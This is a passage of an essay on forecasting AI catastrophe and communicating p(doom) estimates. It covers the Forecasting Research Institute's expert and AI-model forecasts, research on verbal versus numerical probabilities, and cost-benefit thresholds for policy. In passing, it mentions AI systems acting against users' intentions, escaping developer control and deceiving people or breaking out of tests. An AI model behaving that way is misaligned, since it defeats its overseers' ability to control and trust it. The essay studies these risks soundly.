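Forecasters can also build a record by predicting harms that would leave people alive to count them. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, about the chance of an incident in which AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave this a 62% chance and the superforecasters 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The superforecasters' low 2022 forecast for extinction therefore did not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless. They seem to doubt that harm on this scale leads to harm on the largest scale.

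In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts the same questions to four leading models every week and reports their median answer. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and submits a probability, a short explanation and its main sources. The questions cover human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their users' intentions, at several levels of severity. An event can reach a given level through deaths or equivalent damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, so an expensive cyberattack could count even if it killed nobody.

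AIRO also asks about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The first results can be set beside the answers of LEAP's experts to a similar question a few months earlier:

| Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford, writing soon after the launch, gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, so the figure may have moved by more than a percentage point within weeks. Forecasts should change in response to news, but a change of this size could also be noise. The institute could distinguish the two by running the same models twice on the same day. The first run would not influence the second, as it could with human experts who remembered their answers.

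One reason to take the models seriously as forecasters is that in July 2026 one of them reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of predictions about real events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how their success declines on other kinds of question. Extinction is about as far from a traditional question as possible. The models have also learned from what people write, including the XPT's medians and the arguments of people who fear AI, so AIRO is not an independent check on human opinion. If everyone who wrote about AI shared an error, the models could easily have learned it too.

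The smaller harms are the more promising part of the project. Harford points out that people can observe them and might learn something about larger risks from them. A few years of results would show whether AIRO's figures for incidents that cost $1 billion or kill 1,000 people are too high or too low. But using those results to estimate the risk of an event that killed a tenth of humanity would mean extrapolating from 1,000 deaths to about 800,000 times as many. titotal's calculation about terrorism extended a curve over a range not much longer than that, and a small change in the curve's slope changed the answer by a factor of thousands.

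The causes may also differ. Most small disasters would probably come from accidents, criminals or software faults, while the disaster Evan Hubinger fears would come from systems that improve themselves. A world with many billion-dollar cyberattacks might therefore be no closer to that disaster than a world with few, and it might even be safer if the attacks persuaded governments to act.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that do bear on extinction by asking people which events would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Each tree starts from an event with a near deadline and branches according to whether it happens, and each branch has its own probability of disaster. This applies the idea that a p(doom) commits its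 holder to predictions about the near future. When the deadline comes, anyone can check whether the event happened and whether the person changed their estimate to the probability on that branch, but not whether that probability was right.

AIRO uses a version of this. It asks each model how the risk would change if AI abilities grew faster than expected over the next six months, reaching the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. The median answer was that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, rising from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Researchers will soon know how fast AI abilities grew, but they will have no way to observe the 1.42-fold change in risk. If 2030 passes without AI killing a tenth of humanity, this will favour the experts' 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by a ratio of only 99.7 to 99.53, or about 1.002.

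## Whether stating a number informs or misleads

Nobody can score a p(doom) before its deadline, but people react to it as soon as they hear it. Critics say that a bare percentage misleads people through false precision, meaning that it is more exact than the evidence warrants. This criticism combines two claims, that the speaker's number conveys no more than a vague phrase would, and that audiences take the number to be more scientific than it is. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly in national security and climate science.

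### What listeners assume about an expert's percentage

People who publish a p(doom) often defend it as only a report of their own uncertainty. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts that they mean it this way but argues that most listeners take it as more than that. The probabilities most people encounter are mainly rain forecasts, surgical risks and polls, which experts produce by an established procedure. A researcher at an AI company sounds like an expert, so listeners assume that "20%" also came from such a procedure. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and then admits to having guessed, which would anger the client even if the guess was sincere.

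Evan Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before his "more than 10%", but the CBS News headline left those words out. Valentine gives no evidence of what listeners assume. The closest experiments had a surprising result. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, asked American military officers, other officials and members of the public to judge proposals such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that there was a 65% chance. If numbers made estimates seem more rigorous than they were, the second group should have been more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information.

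In one sample of 199 officers and officials, numbers instead made people more cautious. Their average support for the rescue was 4.5 out of 7 with numbers and 5.3 with words, while their support for waiting was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. The public also became more cautious with numbers. In a second sample of officials, the fall in support for the rescue was too small to distinguish from chance.

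This is good evidence against one fear about numbers, but it is hard to apply to AI. The rescue was clearly the risky option, whereas people disagree about whether building advanced AI or restricting it is riskier, so a cautious audience might favour either. The experiment also does not address Valentine's question, because it measured what participants would do, not where they thought the numbers came from.

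In a second experiment, using numbers did make people more overconfident, especially those who were poor at the task. Participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. One possible reason for the difference is that a person who wants to admit a little doubt may write 95%, while the phrase "very likely" covers anything from 80% upwards. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of it significantly improved the judgements of national security officials.

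### Whether words are any clearer

Valentine suggests four ways for researchers to avoid misleading people, each with a drawback. They can explain that no good model exists before they give their number, but others may quote the number alone. They can cite a survey of the field, which is accurate but doesn't give their own view. They can decline to give a figure and say that the risk is far too high, which conveys very little. Or they can say that there is "a small but serious chance" that AI kills everyone, which leaves out their numerical estimate.

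In March 1951, an official American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and they disagreed too, with answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

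A vague phrase may have contributed to the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that America's military chiefs privately gave the plan a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

Kent's remedy was a scale of five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

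A 10% chance of human extinction counts as "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale. The scale suits ordinary events, and most p(doom) figures fall into its bottom category or below it. But Kent also reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to plan for them. A person who rejects every p(doom) figure could reasonably call extinction by AI "possible" in this sense.

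Even a published scale has limited effect, because readers don't follow it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. If readers treat low probabilities the same way, many will worry too much when a scientist calls a disaster "very unlikely".

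Half of the design tested a remedy. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and another saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group understood the terms better, and for the most extreme terms the share of correct readings doubled. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the numbers in view, only about 40% of answers matched the official definitions, perhaps because people's opinions about the climate affected what they thought they had read. Opinions about AI could have the same effect. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) recommends always printing the phrase and the numerical range together.

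Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that people put both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" at 15% to 19%. But when participants completed a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". In a later experiment, a range of 10% to 33% drew attention to the event happening, as "a small probability" did.

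Stating a percentage therefore affects how people think about the risk. "AI will probably not kill everyone" and "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" can express the same credence, but the second prompts people to imagine how it would happen. It may not alarm them more, since in the later experiment the wording made no difference to how concerned participants were.

People can also agree on a number and disagree about whether it is large. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Khan's case supports them, but it also shows that stating a number can be useful. If she had said only that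 she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she considered a 15% risk compatible with optimism.

### How much detail forecasters can justify

The claim that the digits in people's stated probabilities carry no information is easier to test, because researchers can remove the digits and check whether accuracy falls. Friedman and colleagues did this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made in Philip Tetlock's tournament. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With two categories, for example, 60% and 95% both become 75%. If forecasters couldn't tell a 60% event from a 95% event, this rounding would not make their forecasts less accurate.

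It did cost them something, as the average increase in their Brier scores shows (a higher score is worse):

| Forecasters | Seven categories (phrases that US intelligence recommends) | Three categories ("low", "medium" and "high" confidence) | Two categories ("we judge that" it will or won't) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
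| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good and partly because a few questions inflate the averages. Using two categories made their scores 142% worse on the median question.

Percentages were clearly better than the coarsest phrases. But the average forecaster lost almost no accuracy with seven well-defined phrases, and only 1.9% when the seven categories were of equal width. Few people who talk about AI use phrases with agreed definitions, so in practice the choice is usually between a number and a phrase like "a serious chance", and the number is better.

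Precise numbers were less clearly useful at the ends of the scale. When ordinary forecasters gave a probability below about 14% or above 86%, replacing it with the midpoint of that range made their average Brier score worse but improved their average logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. The same replacement made superforecasters' scores much worse. Most p(doom) figures are below 14%, so how informative their exact values are probably depends on who gives them. The study can't settle this for AI, because forecasters made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the question closed.

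The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. The test was cautious, and equal-width categories suit small risks poorly because they treat 0.01% and 5% as the same. Still, it doesn't support the decimals in Liam Robins's 17.42%. If 17.42% were exactly the right credence, rounding it to 17% would worsen the expected Brier score of 0.144 by (0.1742 − 0.17)², or about 0.00002. The extra digits don't reduce accuracy, so any harm comes from readers assuming that they were measured.

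### Whether a government may act on a number

Harford points out that people make forecasts for many purposes, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even a forecast meant to guide a decision may not help. He describes planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the company would still have made the wrong product. Likewise, an accurate p(doom) wouldn't reveal how a disaster would begin or which law would prevent it. Harford therefore questions whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI.

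Stating a number can be informative if the discussion continues. Two people who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and 30% know that they disagree, and they may find out where by comparing their reasons step by step. If they only exchange numbers, Harford's doubt is justified.

Governments have a further problem because their decisions bind people who don't accept the estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If it bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it must be able to explain to the people the ban disadvantages why the risk is high enough to justify it. An official can't do this by quoting a forecaster who can't explain the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor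 don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

Courts apply a similar principle, under which a jury should not convict someone just because people of that kind are usually guilty, however high the probability. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives an example from intelligence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that it was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could find no other part of one, so he reported the conclusion with "low confidence". Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required proof of an imminent threat. Israel bombed the building that September, and international inspectors later concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Hayden's belief about the building was probably right,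 but Bush still had a good reason not to bomb another country because of it.

Some forecasters reply that a government that refuses numbers still relies on forecasts. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, but one that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast without a number when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. In the essay, they only promise to argue the point later.

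Forecasters also think officials can learn from how an estimate changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. However, a government that acted on the 70% estimate could also have shown its citizens photographs of Russian troops at the border.

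The reply justifies using numbers inside government, but citizens still need reasons they can examine, and a number alone isn't one. Supporters of a law on AI could offer the public evidence of models that deceive people or break out of tests, and use a probability to show how seriously they take that evidence. Whether that is enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. For new medicines, most governments put it on the company, which has to show that its drug is safe before anyone can buy it. Choosing between these approaches is a political decision that a p(doom) can't settle.

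### When the size of the number matters

Once a government has decided that it may act, it can work out how precise an estimate it needs. Suppose a measure costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the disaster were otherwise going to happen. If p is the probability of the disaster without the measure, the measure avoids a loss of p × L on average. It is worth its cost if p × L > C, or:

p > C / L

The £1 billion safety measure from the earlier examples would cut the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The avoidable loss is therefore £1 trillion, and the measure's threshold is 0.1% because £1 billion is 0.1% of that loss. The table compares this measure with one that has the same effect but costs £50 billion. It uses two probabilities from the XPT: the superforecasters' median for 2100, about 0.4%, and the AI experts' 75th percentile, 12%.

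| Cost | Threshold | Average loss avoided if p = 0.4% | Average loss avoided if p = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 0.1% | £4 billion, so act | £120 billion, so act |
| £50 billion | 5% | £4 billion, so don't act | £120 billion, so act |

Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 30 should still vote the same way on the cheaper measure, so arguing about p(doom) first would waste their time. They should vote differently on the more expensive one, because the threshold for supporting it lies between their estimates.

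The rule assumes we know how well the measure works, which may be as uncertain as p. If the £1 billion measure cuts the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the avoidable loss falls to £100 billion and the threshold rises to 1%, so the superforecasters' figure is no longer high enough to justify it. If the measure makes a disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI do, no value of p justifies it.

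Another reader of their essay noticed a problem with p. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for the Earth and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The chance of an impact is then close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Astronomers avoid this confusion by assuming that nobody intervenes, as NASA did for 2024 YR4. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product. The rule requires the probability of disaster if a government does everything it otherwise would except adopt the measure in question. If someone's p(doom) is 1% because they expect strict laws, that figure is not a reason to oppose those laws. People who publish estimates rarely say whether they have assumed that the measure will be adopted.

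The costs and losses must also be in the same units. Suppose a government values each life at £2 million, roughly the figure that British transport planners use. Eight billion lives are then worth £16,000 trillion, and cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth is worth £1,600 trillion multiplied by the probability of extinction. Spending £1 billion to do so is justified if that probability is above about 1 in 1.6 million, and almost every published p(doom) is. But if the measure were a halt to AI development that cost £50 trillion in lost growth, the threshold would be about 3%, and the estimates of 0.4% and 12% would again support different decisions.

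Some people include the value of everyone who might ever be born in the avoidable loss, which makes it so large that any probability above zero exceeds the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. With losses that large, the rule gives the same result for a serious estimate as for an invented one, which is a good reason not to apply it there. The rule also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them, so it doesn't show why a particular company should bear the cost.

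### What a published estimate should state

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, and they praise the XPT for providing one. Friedman and Zeckhauser's work suggests what else to include. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information could change the estimate. Together with an event, a deadline and conditions, these would make an estimate usable by someone who doesn't know the speaker. An imaginary researcher might fill them in like this:

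| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the deaths of at least 90% of people |
| Deadline | the end of 2036 |
| Conditions | governments pass no major new laws on AI |
| Estimate and basis | 10%, a personal judgement based on experiments with current models, with no tested theory |
| Range | well-informed colleagues give from 0.5% to 40% |
| What would change it | 20% if an AI system escapes its developer's control for a month before 2029, and 5% if none does |

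The last row commits the researcher to a one in three chance of such an escape, by the averaging rule described earlier, and other people can check that forecast in 2029. A government can tell from the conditions whether the researcher already assumed that the law it is considering would be in force.

No newspaper will print the whole table, and Valentine is right that long explanations get cut when a researcher is quoted. In the IPCC experiment, readers understood a phrase better when its number was in the same sentence than when they could consult a table of definitions. This suggests that a researcher can partly solve the problem by putting the most important qualification in the same sentence as the number, as in "My guess, with no tested model behind it, is 10% by 2036."
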